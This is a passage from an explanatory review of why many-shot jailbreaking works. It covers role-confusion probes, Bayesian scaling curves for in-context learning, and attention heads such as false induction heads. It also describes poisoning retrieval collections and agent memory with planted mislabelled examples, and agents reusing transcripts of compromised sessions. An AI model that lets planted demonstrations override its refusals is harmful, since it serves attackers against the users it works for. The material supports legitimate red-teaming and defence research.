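These results are good evidence that role confusion predicts obedience, but weaker evidence that it causes obedience, because the researchers varied the text and not the activations. A template that makes a command sound more like the user's may also make it more prominent or urgent. The link did hold among the templates that claimed to come from the user, which rules out one alternative explanation. A stronger test would use activation steering to raise or lower the user score while keeping the text the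 same.

### Can role confusion explain learning from examples?

Ye and colleagues did not run their probes on many-shot prompts, and they leave open whether other families of attack fit the theory. Anil and colleagues' "banana" and "orange" experiment fits the theory because the model identified the speakers from the conversation alone.

Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers was still rising at 205 forged examples. This is harder to explain if refusals fail because the model mistakes a forged answer for its own. A single fluent forged answer already sounds like the assistant, so 5 should work nearly as well as 200.

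A supporter of the theory could reply that the confusion accumulates, with each forged turn making the others more convincing. Researchers could check this by running a role probe on many-shot prompts of increasing length. If the forged turns' assistant score rose along with the success rate, that would strongly support the theory. If the score levelled off after a few turns while the success rate kept rising, the extra examples would have to work in some other way.

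Existing evidence slightly favours another cause. When Anil and colleagues changed the tags on their insult demonstrations, the intercept moved but the slope hardly did. If a model learned from examples only by taking them for its own words, it should learn more slowly when the roles were swapped. Perhaps the perceived role affects where the curve starts, and the number of examples determines how it changes from there. This is only a guess, since the forged answers still sounded like an assistant under any tag.

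Ye and colleagues also found that a token's system score falls the further it is from the start, and that adding system tags makes no difference. They offer this as the reason system prompts lose priority as they get longer. It does not explain many-shot jailbreaking, though, because the system prompt stays at the start however many demonstrations follow it.

Role confusion is not necessary for in-context learning. If a user pastes a list of film reviews with swapped labels into a message, clearly as the user's own material, a capable model will often follow the swap even though it has no reason to mistake the list for its own output. Base models also learn from demonstrations, and they have not been trained on an assistant role that they could confuse with anything.

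It might still explain why the learning affects the model's own conduct. In principle, a model could treat a hundred harmful exchanges as a document about some other assistant, describe the pattern accurately and keep refusing. That may be harder when the exchanges look like its own earlier turns. Researchers could test this by presenting the same demonstrations both as the assistant's earlier turns and as a quoted transcript of a different company's chatbot, then comparing the intercepts and exponents. Ye and colleagues' theory predicts that the quoted version would be much weaker if the quotation marks lowered the assistant score. The quotation marks might not lower it, since the tags had so little effect in the gardening conversation.

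Even if models perceived roles better, the instruction hierarchy would still have a gap, because it ranks instructions, not examples. Users often want a model to learn from documents, as when they ask for a new report in the style of last year's. The model then has to decide which patterns in the document the user wants it to copy, and it can't tell this just from knowing where the document came from.

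### When a third party supplies the examples

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Agents may also have a memory of notes or records from earlier sessions. An attacker who can write to either can get text into other people's prompts, and that text could be a set of examples.

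NIST lists knowledge base poisoning as a technique of indirect prompt injection. It reports that researchers have controlled a system's answers to particular questions by planting documents, and that a single document can be enough. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an injection in an agent's memory or a document collection affects every later session that draws on it.

OWASP's separate list of risks for agents includes an entry on memory and context poisoning. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes the central problem as agents carrying untrusted input forward as well as processing it. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, attackers might want to plant false knowledge, bias the agent's logic or trigger hidden behaviour in later sessions.

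These sources describe poisoned memory in general, and the danger from planted examples in particular is largely inferred. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort customer reviews into positive and negative. For each new review, the software finds the eight most similar labelled reviews and puts them in the prompt as demonstrations. Somebody then slips mislabelled reviews into the collection. A filter that looks for commands would find none, and each entry looks like a clerical error.

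In Krishna Kumar's experiment, eight film reviews with swapped labels reduced a small Llama model to guessing, so planted reviews could badly disrupt the sorting. They wouldn't need to make up much of the collection, because what matters is their share of the eight reviews the software retrieves. An attacker interested in one product only has to affect searches about that product.

Retrieval also limits how many demonstrations reach the model. An application that retrieves eight passages cannot deliver hundreds of demonstrations unless the passages are very long, and Claude 2.0 refused nearly all policy-breaking requests after only a handful. However, about eight demonstrations were enough to elicit insults half the time. For now, planted examples seem more likely to cause wrong labels and rude replies than a general failure to refuse harmful requests. That could change as developers use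 larger context windows to retrieve more text at once.

Memory creates a further difficulty for agents that save transcripts of their work and consult them as a guide to later tasks. If an attacker once gets such an agent to misbehave, the transcript of that session becomes a demonstration for the next one. The assistant turns in the transcript are genuine, so a model with perfect role perception would identify them as its own output. If it trusts that output as Ye and colleagues describe, continuing in the same way would be reasonable. To prevent this, the agent would need a record of which past sessions involved untrusted text, or a way to check the quality of transcripts before reusing them.

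In these cases a stranger writes the text and the user is the victim, as in an ordinary indirect injection, but the text influences the model through examples instead of commands. This fits OWASP's definition of prompt injection, and it fits NIST's because untrusted input has ended up in a trusted party's prompt. But calling both kinds of attack prompt injection could mislead a developer into relying on a filter that removes instructions, which would let the examples through. Limiting an agent's permissions would be more useful, because it restricts the damage from both commands and examples.

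## The view that examples are evidence about which behaviour is wanted

One explanation of many-shot jailbreaking is that each demonstration is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including people who will answer any question. Safety training makes the model unlikely to write like those people in an assistant's turn, but may not remove its ability to do so. On this view, a demonstration in which an assistant answers a harmful request is evidence that this assistant answers such requests, and enough demonstrations outweigh the safety training.

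### Picking a concept from the prompt

The explanation goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), who wanted to know how a model trained only to predict the next word could learn from examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, they start from the consistency of documents. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which kind of document it is reading, and Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a concept. When a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt is not a biography, but it links names to nationalities, as the concept behind biographies does.

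In symbols, with a sum over all the concepts the model has learned:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{concept, prompt})\; P(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The prediction is a weighted average of what each concept would predict, and the examples change the weights. Under Bayes' rule, a concept's weight is proportional to its prior (its probability before the examples) multiplied by the probability it gave to the examples. If the right concept gives each example twice the probability that a rival does, the rival's weight relative to the right concept halves with every example. After ten examples, that relative weight is about a thousandth of its initial value.

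Xie and colleagues proved that the model infers the right concept in this way if that concept is distinct enough from the alternatives. Prompts jump between examples in ways that ordinary documents rarely do. A biography, for instance, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each such jump adds some error, so the proof requires each example to carry more information about the concept than the jumps take away. Longer examples help because the question, as well as the answer, carries information about the concept.

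The proof also makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, simple processes in which an unseen state determines each token, and that the language model has learned this text perfectly. It also assumes that the concept in the prompt occurred in training. This last assumption probably holds for many-shot jailbreaking, since many people on the internet answer dangerous questions helpfully. It is more doubtful for film reviews with swapped labels, which could be why Llama 3.1 needed many more examples to learn shuffled labels than to adopt a psychopathic persona.

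Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text with this structure, a dataset they named GINC. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, learned from examples in the prompt. They developed this ability only when their training text contained the concepts.

### From evidence to a curve

Bigelow and colleagues turned the idea into a formula for how a model's behaviour changes as the prompt gets longer. They consider only two concepts: the taught behaviour $c$ and its complement $c'$, which covers everything else the model might do. For a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

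$$\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \frac{P(c)}{P(c')} \times \frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c')}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of two terms. The first is a constant, $b$, the log-odds of the taught behaviour before any examples. If safety training has made the behaviour unlikely, $b$ is negative. The second is the evidence from the examples, which would be $gN$ if each of $N$ examples added the same amount $g$.

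Real models learn more slowly than that. Because of the power law that Anil and colleagues had measured, Bigelow and colleagues assume that later examples add less, and they multiply the evidence by a discount of $N^{-a}$. They also add a term for activation steering, in which $m$ is the strength of the steering and $s$ is the model's sensitivity to it:

$$\text{log-odds} = b + g\,N^{1-a} + s\,m, \qquad P(\text{taught behaviour}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{log-odds}}}$$

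The second formula is the sigmoid function, which converts log-odds into a probability. (The signs in the paper vary between equations, but its results only make sense if positive log-odds favour the taught behaviour.) Steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret it as a change to the prior, whereas examples add evidence without changing the prior.

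Some invented constants show how this works. Suppose that $b = -4$, $g = 0.8$ and $a = 0.5$, without steering. The evidence is then 0.8 times the square root of the number of examples. The other two columns change one constant each:

| Examples | $b=-4$, $g=0.8$ | $b=-8$, $g=0.8$ | $b=-4$, $g=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 25 | 50% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 98% | 50% | 1.8% |
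| 400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.8% |

The taught behaviour becomes more likely than not where the log-odds pass zero. Setting them to zero and solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{-b - s\,m}{g}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

The crossover in the first column is at $(4/0.8)^2 = 25$ examples. Doubling the resistance to $b = -8$ moves it to 100, which is only an inconvenience for an attacker. With $g = 0$ there is no crossover at any length. If $s = 2$, steering the first model towards the behaviour with $m = 1$ lowers the crossover from 25 examples to about 6, and steering away from it with $m = -1$ raises it to about 56.

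The formula also explains why a model's behaviour can change suddenly even though the evidence builds up smoothly. In the first column, the first 4 examples together add 1.6 to the log-odds, as do the 16 examples just before the crossover. But the first 4 raise the probability by less than 7 percentage points, while the 16 raise it by 33, because the sigmoid is nearly flat when the probability is close to 0 or 1 and steep in between. A developer who tries a model with a few harmful examples and sees almost no failures may have stopped just before the steep part. If the software always picks the likelier of two answers, the change is even more abrupt, because the answer flips at exactly 50%.

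The discount on later examples is the weakest part of the derivation, because Bayes' rule gives no reason to count the hundredth independent example for less than the first. A careful reader might still discount later examples because one person chose them all, but Bigelow and colleagues take the discount from measured curves rather than from an argument like this.

The result also doesn't quite match the power law it came from. Between 100 and 400 examples, the negative log-likelihood in the first column falls almost 3,000-fold, while a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor would only halve it. The two curves can look alike over the range researchers have measured but give very different forecasts for longer prompts.

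### Tests on personas and swapped labels

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each about one persona. The personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. In each set, the persona's answer was "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest, so a model could not succeed just by learning to say yes. The prompts contained up to 128 examples. To calculate the steering direction, the researchers averaged the model's activations over each of two contrasting sets of text and took the difference between the averages.

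They then fitted the constants to the model's average probabilities, leaving out some steering strengths each time, and predicted the results for the strengths they had left out. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and measured probabilities, and between the predicted and measured crossover points:

| Model | Probabilities | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
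| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula also worked for the shuffled sentiment labels, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the model was already inclined to show, such as an interest in science. It was again 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which began to match the personas after only a few examples.

These correlations are impressive for a formula with four constants, but they are a weaker test than they seem. The probabilities run from near 0 to near 1, so other S-shaped curves might correlate with them almost as well. And because the researchers held out steering strengths, the test provides little evidence about prompts longer than the ones they used to fit the curve, which matter most to someone worried about million-token context windows.

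When steering is too strong, it also stops working as the formula predicts, and the probability of the persona's answer drifts back towards 50%, even after many examples. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may store the concept in a non-linear way, or that their method of finding the direction may have failed.

The curves describe averages over many prompts. Bigelow and colleagues note a parallel in psychology, where individual people often reason badly about evidence but the average of their answers is close to the ideal. Averages help a developer estimate how often a model will fail, but are less useful for predicting whether a particular prompt will make the model fail.

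The formula also simplifies by using only two concepts, so it counts compliance, content and format as a single taught behaviour. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) replaced the two concepts with a space of several related ones. They gave a model stories one sentence at a time and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10.

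The ratings moved smoothly through a space with few dimensions, and the researchers could predict them from the model's activations and shift them by steering. But evidence arrives much less regularly in a story than in a list of examples, so the researchers could not model it with one simple curve. Many-shot prompts are lists, which are easier to model. An attack that used a long, meandering conversation would probably be harder to forecast.

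### What instruction tuning changes

If the evidence view is right, training can make a model more resistant in two ways. It can lower the prior probability of the harmful behaviour, or it can make the demonstrations weaker evidence for it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) investigated which of these happens in practice in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*.

They derived their own curve from Bayes' rule. Let $\rho$ be the prior of the taught behaviour, $p_1$ the probability of a typical example under that behaviour, and $p_0$ its probability under the alternatives. With these two groups of behaviours, the probability of the next example after $n$ examples is

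$$P(\text{next example} \mid n) = \frac{\rho\,p_1^{kn+1} + (1-\rho)\,p_0^{kn+1}}{\rho\,p_1^{kn} + (1-\rho)\,p_0^{kn}}$$

Here $k$ is the efficiency of learning, or how much of an ideal update the model makes for each example. Suppose $\rho$ is 1%, $p_1$ is 0.9, $p_0$ is 0.3 and $k$ is 1. Each example then triples the odds of the taught behaviour. The probability of the next example starts at 31% and reaches 57% after four examples and 89% after eight. It can never exceed 90%, which is $p_1$, its probability under the taught behaviour.

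Lowering the prior has surprisingly little effect in this case. If safety training cut $\rho$ a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the taught behaviour would become the more likely one after about 8 examples instead of about 4. Each example multiplies the odds of the taught behaviour, so an attacker can offset a much lower prior with a few more examples.

In Arora and colleagues' Bayesian curve, every example counts equally and $k$ only changes the rate, while in Bigelow and colleagues' curve, later examples count for less. Doubling a negative $b$ would double the crossover in the first curve and, with $a = 0.5$, quadruple it in the second. How much protection a lower prior gives therefore depends on which Bayesian model is used.

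Arora and colleagues first tested their Bayesian curve on small models they had trained on GINC, where they knew the true prior. The priors they recovered from the curve were noisy but roughly equal, consistent with the true prior. They compared the curve's fit with that of three others: the power law, Anil and colleagues' version of it that levels off for short prompts, and a logistic curve chosen only for its shape. All four fitted the full data about equally well. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve's typical error was 4.9% of the average probability. The power law's error was 6.2%, the logistic curve's 8.1% and the levelling power law's 11.4%.

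This is the paper's best evidence that the Bayesian form captures something real, since predicting new data is harder than fitting old data. However, the evidence comes from artificial text with exactly the structure the theory assumes.

The researchers then ran the same comparison on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They filled each model's context window, using reasoning questions, persona questions and many-shot prompts built from HarmBench. The average error was 16.0% for the logistic curve, 16.3% for the Bayesian one, and 16.4% and 16.8% for the two power laws. The logistic curve's small lead over the Bayesian one was statistically significant, but the Bayesian curve's lead over the power laws was not. Arora and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with a Bayesian account but do not prove it.

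The same comparison is evidence against a rival explanation, Anil and colleagues' simplified model of attention. That model predicts only a plain power law, but curves that level off at both ends tended to fit the real language models better. Arora and colleagues conclude that the simplified model cannot be the true mechanism. Their argument weakens that model but leaves open other explanations that involve attention.

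Arora and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned one. In the fitted curves, tuning lowered the prior of the harmful behaviours on both HarmBench and the persona questions. But in both versions, with enough examples, the posterior (the probability after the evidence) still rose until it levelled off near its maximum. They concluded that tuning makes harmful behaviour less likely at the start but no harder to learn from a prompt. They suggested this may be because tuning uses much less computing power than pretraining.

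The conclusion fits with Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly moved the intercept of the power law, but it is less secure than it sounds. The researchers constrained their fits so that examples of the taught behaviour are always more probable under that behaviour than under the alternatives. This constraint forces the posterior to approach 100% eventually, whatever the data look like. The result is still informative because the posterior did so within the context window and the tuned model's measured behaviour followed. However, it comes from only one pair of models, and the constants can be trusted only as far as the curve they come from, which fits no better than its rivals.

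Arora and colleagues' own experiments on artificial text show that training can change more than the prior. They fine-tuned small models to favour one of five sources of text. Light supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the prior, and larger models needed more of it before the prior shifted. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the probabilities the models gave to typical text from the other four sources. Preference optimisation changed these probabilities for all five sources, and it changed the shape of the curves so much that none of the four formulas fitted well.

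So training could still work even if the evidence view is right. If targeted fine-tuning made the demonstrations weaker evidence, the view would predict the flatter curve that Ackerman and Panickssery found. In principle, a model could learn that attackers write long dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Refusing at the end would then fit such a dialogue as well as complying would, so further examples would no longer favour compliance. This would be one way to get $g = 0$ in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

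### Whether models obey Bayes' rule

A curve that fits is only indirect evidence that models reason in a Bayesian way. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models have a property that every Bayesian learner must have.

They explain it with a drug trial. A company plans to test a headache drug on 100 patients and has results for 50. It could use a language model to predict the next patient's result directly, or it could have the model invent results for some of the missing patients and add them to the prompt before predicting. Invented results contain no new information, so if the order of patients doesn't matter, the predictions with and without them should agree on average over many rounds of invention. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If a model lacks it, its predictions are shifting because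 of data it made up.

Falck and colleagues used simulated data to test the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, in models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, the researchers gave the models 50 flips of a biased coin and had them continue the sequence. Most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical task written in words. The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis.

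They acknowledge that any approximate learner will make occasional errors and that these accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore kept the sequences short and checked whether the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner. Failures on short sequences are stronger evidence against the Bayesian view, since fewer errors have had time to accumulate.

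Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the result but dispute its importance. An exact Bayesian learner would ignore the order of independent examples, and language models do not. To find out how much this sensitivity to order reduces accuracy, they measured in bits how much worse a model's predictions are than an ideal Bayesian learner's. One bit is the information in a fair coin flip. After 256 observations from a biased coin, the gap was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version.

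After 256 flips, nearly any sensible method gives the same answer, so a small gap might only mean that both learners had counted correctly. Chlon and colleagues therefore also looked at shorter sequences and added a comparison method that predicts the frequencies seen so far. With four possible symbols and only four observations, the 7-billion-parameter model was closer to the Bayesian learner than to this method by 0.76 bits. Like the Bayesian learner, the model gave some probability to symbols that had not appeared yet.

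They traced the sensitivity to order to the way transformers encode each token's position. When they restarted the position numbers at each example, the variation between orders fell about 21-fold. Order had almost no effect on small transformers that they trained without position encoding.

Both sides reject the claim that a language model is an exact Bayesian learner, and Chlon and colleagues say their experiments do not show that models literally sample from a posterior. Only the weaker claim, that models are approximately Bayesian, matters for many-shot jailbreaking, because formulas like Bigelow and colleagues' predict averages over many prompts. The martingale test also differs from an attack, because the model extends data it invented itself, while an attacker supplies the examples. But both sets of experiments mostly used coins and numbers, and a model might be nearly Bayesian about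 coins but not about refusals.

Newer models can apply Bayes' rule well when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models state their probabilities outright. In one task, the models had to identify an invented protein from a series of experiments, given all the information they needed to calculate the right answer. Without reasoning, their probabilities soon departed from the correct ones. Recent models often picked the right protein but gave it too high or too low a probability. With reasoning switched on, they came close to the exact answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed a harder version when it could run code.

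That is a different ability from the one an attacker exploits. A model can calculate probabilities for a protein because it has a list of hypotheses and has been asked to weigh them. In an attack, nobody asks it to calculate the probability that it is a psychopath. The good results with reasoning therefore do not support the evidence view. The poor results without reasoning do not refute it either, because a model might use evidence well in its predictions and still report probabilities badly.

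### Looking for beliefs in the activations

A more direct test of the account is to look inside the model for the weights on different concepts. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) did this in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, using small transformers they trained from scratch. In one experiment, each training sequence consisted of rolls of one biased die from a fixed collection, and the model had to infer which die produced them.

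Yan and colleagues found a direction in the activations for each die. Part way through a sequence, the activations were close to a weighted average of these directions, and the weights matched the probabilities Bayes' rule gives for each die. As the sequence grew longer, the average moved towards the direction for the correct die.

Models that had trained on enough different dice could also predict the rolls of dice outside the training collection, but they did so from running statistics of the sequence, which they stored in a nearly separate part of the activations. The same model could therefore recognise a familiar task or learn an unfamiliar one, using different internal mechanisms. If large models do the same, harmful demonstrations might mostly lead them to recall a behaviour from pretraining, while swapped labels require them to learn something new.

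Yan and colleagues also examined an instruction-tuned language model on the persona questions that Bigelow and colleagues had used. The model's weights on the personas shifted with each additional example much as a posterior would. This supports the evidence view better than a fitted curve does, because it concerns the model's internal state as well as its answers. However, the method did not reveal stable directions of this kind in a model that Yan and colleagues trained on sequences with hidden patterns of nested brackets, which no short summary can capture.

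Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, so these weights may be located there. They do not know how the model updates the weights, including which parts of the network compare the demonstrations with each concept and whether those parts come before or after the layers where steering works.

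## The view that attention heads copy the pattern

If a model keeps a running estimate of which behaviour the prompt calls for, some part of the network must carry information from the demonstrations to the position where the reply begins. Attention heads are the obvious candidates, because in a standard transformer only they move information between positions. In its simplest form, the circuit view holds that a many-shot prompt works by copying, in which certain heads find earlier requests that resemble the current one and make the model more likely to respond as the assistant did there. This view is in one respect easier to test than the evidence view, because a researcher can switch off a head and see what changes.

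### Induction heads

At each position in the text, an attention head gives that position and all earlier ones weights that add up to 1. It reads information from each position in proportion to its weight and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. An induction head uses this to continue a repeated sequence.

Suppose that a story introduces a character called Pell Ondry, and much later the word "Pell" appears again. (Treat each name as one token.) Two heads work together to predict the surname:

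1. At "Ondry", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and leaves a record at "Ondry" that this token was "Pell". Researchers call this a previous-token head.
2. At the second "Pell", the induction head, which is in a later layer, attends to positions whose record matches the current token. Here that is the position of "Ondry".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, which makes "Ondry" more likely as the next token.

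The induction head depends on the earlier head's record, so *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism as two-layer. The two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argues that these heads drive in-context learning in general. In small models, the heads appeared abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improved, and removing the heads weakened it. But the measure of in-context learning was broad. It compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, so anything in the earlier text that helps prediction would count.

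### A head that averages the demonstrations

Anil and colleagues built their toy model of many-shot prompts around a head of this kind. Their example is a harmless prompt: "banana → yellow, grass → green, blood → red, sky →". In the early layers, the information in each demonstration collects on its last token, such as "yellow". In a middle layer, a single head attends equally to all of these tokens and writes the average of their information to the final arrow. The remaining layers combine that average with the word "sky" to produce an answer.

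If $v_i$ is what the head would write after attending only to demonstration $i$, then after $n$ demonstrations it writes

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

Each $v_i$ contains something that all the demonstrations share (name the colour) and something peculiar to one of them (a leaning towards "red", say). The peculiar parts tend to cancel as $n$ grows, so $h_n$ approaches the shared part. In any one prompt, the leftover error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. But errors in opposite directions raise and lower the chance of success by about the same amount, so they mostly cancel when the researchers average over many prompts. What is left depends on the square of the error:

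$$\mathbb{E}[\text{success after } n] = \text{limit} + \frac{A}{n} + \text{smaller terms}$$

The constant $A$ depends on how much the demonstrations vary and on how sharply the later layers respond to that variation. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of 1. The April 2024 version of the paper did not average over prompts in this way and gave an exponent of 1/2 for varied demonstrations.

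A power law also arises if every demonstration is identical. The head always gives some attention to the token that marks the start of the text, and this share falls as added demonstrations take up more of the attention. If the start token attracts as much attention as one demonstration, its share with $n$ demonstrations is $1/(n+1)$, or 20% with 4, 6% with 16 and 0.4% with 256. An induction head that continues a string like "a a a a" is a special case of this model.

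The derivation is only weak evidence that real models work this way, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. It also predicts the same exponent for every model, but Anil and colleagues measured larger exponents in larger models. They left testing the mechanism in real models to future work.

### Swapped labels, layer by layer

Literal copying would explain little about jailbreaking, because the requests in a many-shot prompt are all different. A head would have to match them by meaning. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked for heads that do this.

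The experiments used 14 text classification datasets, with tasks such as judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. In the misleading prompts, each class consistently carried another class's label, so all business stories might be labelled "technology". The experiments covered 11 models, three of them instruction-tuned, and the prompts contained up to 40 demonstrations.

After 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with permuted labels than with correct ones, but only 15 points less accurate with random labels. Tasks with more than two labels showed that the model was following the permutation rather than just getting confused. On those tasks, it chose the label that the permutation assigned about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as it had at the start.

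To see where in the network this happens, they used the logit lens. A model normally converts its residual stream into token probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there.

Through the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and permuted labels. From what the researchers call a critical layer onward, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this divergence began between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama 2 7B, it began between layers 13 and 17. The model seems to work out something close to the true label first, then replace it with the label the prompt taught, which Halawi and colleagues call overthinking.

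If so, switching off the late layers should bring back some of the lost accuracy. The researchers set the output of late layers to zero, then did the same to only the attention heads in those layers, and to only the MLPs (the other main component of a layer, which processes each position separately). These are the average accuracies with permuted labels:

| Model | Complete | Late layers off | Late heads off | Late MLPs off |
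|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, switching off the late heads has nearly the same effect as switching off the late layers, while the late MLPs hardly matter. Of the three models, however, GPT-J is the one that best supports this view. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so the differences for GPT-NeoX could easily be noise. Even in GPT-J, 47.7% is far below the 65.5% that the complete model reaches with correct labels.

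Halawi and colleagues then looked at individual heads. They made up a toy task with the labels "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal", and labelled every vegetable in the demonstrations "sport". When such a prompt ends with "beet", some heads attend to the labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". The researchers scored each head by its attention to the labels of items in the same class as the final item, minus the average across the other classes. The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer.

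Halawi and colleagues switched off the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. Across the 14 datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with permuted labels, with only a small loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. Switching off five random heads had very little effect. The output of the five heads also directly raised the wrong label's logit (its score before conversion to probabilities) by 6.5 more than the true label's, compared with an average difference of about zero for random sets of heads. They named the five heads false induction heads.

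The researchers picked the heads using only the toy task, so the heads' effect on 14 other datasets is good evidence that their function is general. But setting them to zero left about three fifths of the gap. The search may have missed some of the responsible parts, or zeroing the heads may have disturbed the rest of the model, since a head's normal output can be far from zero.

The models in the study are old. GPT-J dates from 2021, and the newest, Llama 2, from 2023. Belrose and colleagues soon found the same late drop in accuracy in another small model, and Halawi and colleagues saw it in a preliminary look at injected commands. Later work has used somewhat newer models and different tasks, but apparently no one has published a repeat of the whole experiment on a current large model.

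### From copying a word to carrying a rule

A model given a prompt of mislabelled film reviews can copy its one-word answer from the prompt, but the answer to a many-shot jailbreak may be a page long and appear nowhere in the prompt. Anil and colleagues' mixed prompt drew out deceptive answers although it contained no demonstrations from that category. If attention heads are responsible, they must be able to carry a general rule as well as copy specific words.

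Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues independently found that some attention heads can represent the task a prompt demonstrates. Averaging the output of certain heads over many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as naming a country's capital, produces a single vector, which Todd and colleagues call a function vector and Hendel and colleagues a task vector. When researchers add this vector to the activations of a model whose prompt contains no demonstrations, the model performs the task. The vector therefore represents something like "give the capital" rather than the name of any city.

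*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave the models a random string of 50 tokens twice and measured how strongly each head, on reading a token the second time, attended to the token that had followed it the first time. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a set of demonstrations so that the answers no longer matched the inputs. They then replaced one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

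The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped, and in seven of the models they did not overlap at all. But the scores were correlated, and the best function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than at least 90% of all heads. Removing the best induction heads will therefore often remove heads that carry rules as well.

Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing heads of one kind while keeping the top heads of the other. Removing induction heads but keeping function-vector heads lowered accuracy on tasks with ten demonstrations about as much as removing random heads did, at least in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy sharply, especially in larger models. Induction heads mattered more for the older measure, the difference in loss between the 500th and 50th token. So Olsson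 and colleagues may have been right about what they measured, but it differs from learning a task from examples.

This is evidence against the idea that many-shot jailbreaking is simple copying, but a better version of the circuit view could still be right. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training, while the reverse never happens. They speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism. The false induction heads in GPT-J may be an intermediate form, since they match items by class and not by exact token. Halawi and colleagues did not check whether those heads also carry function vectors.

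### Off-by-one addition

The best worked-out example of heads that carry a rule comes from arithmetic. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. A model that has learned the pattern should answer 7. In the main test, the right answer never appeared among the demonstrations, so a head could not copy it. All six models tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, learned the task to some degree and improved with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. (This lead author is not the Ye of the role-confusion experiments.)

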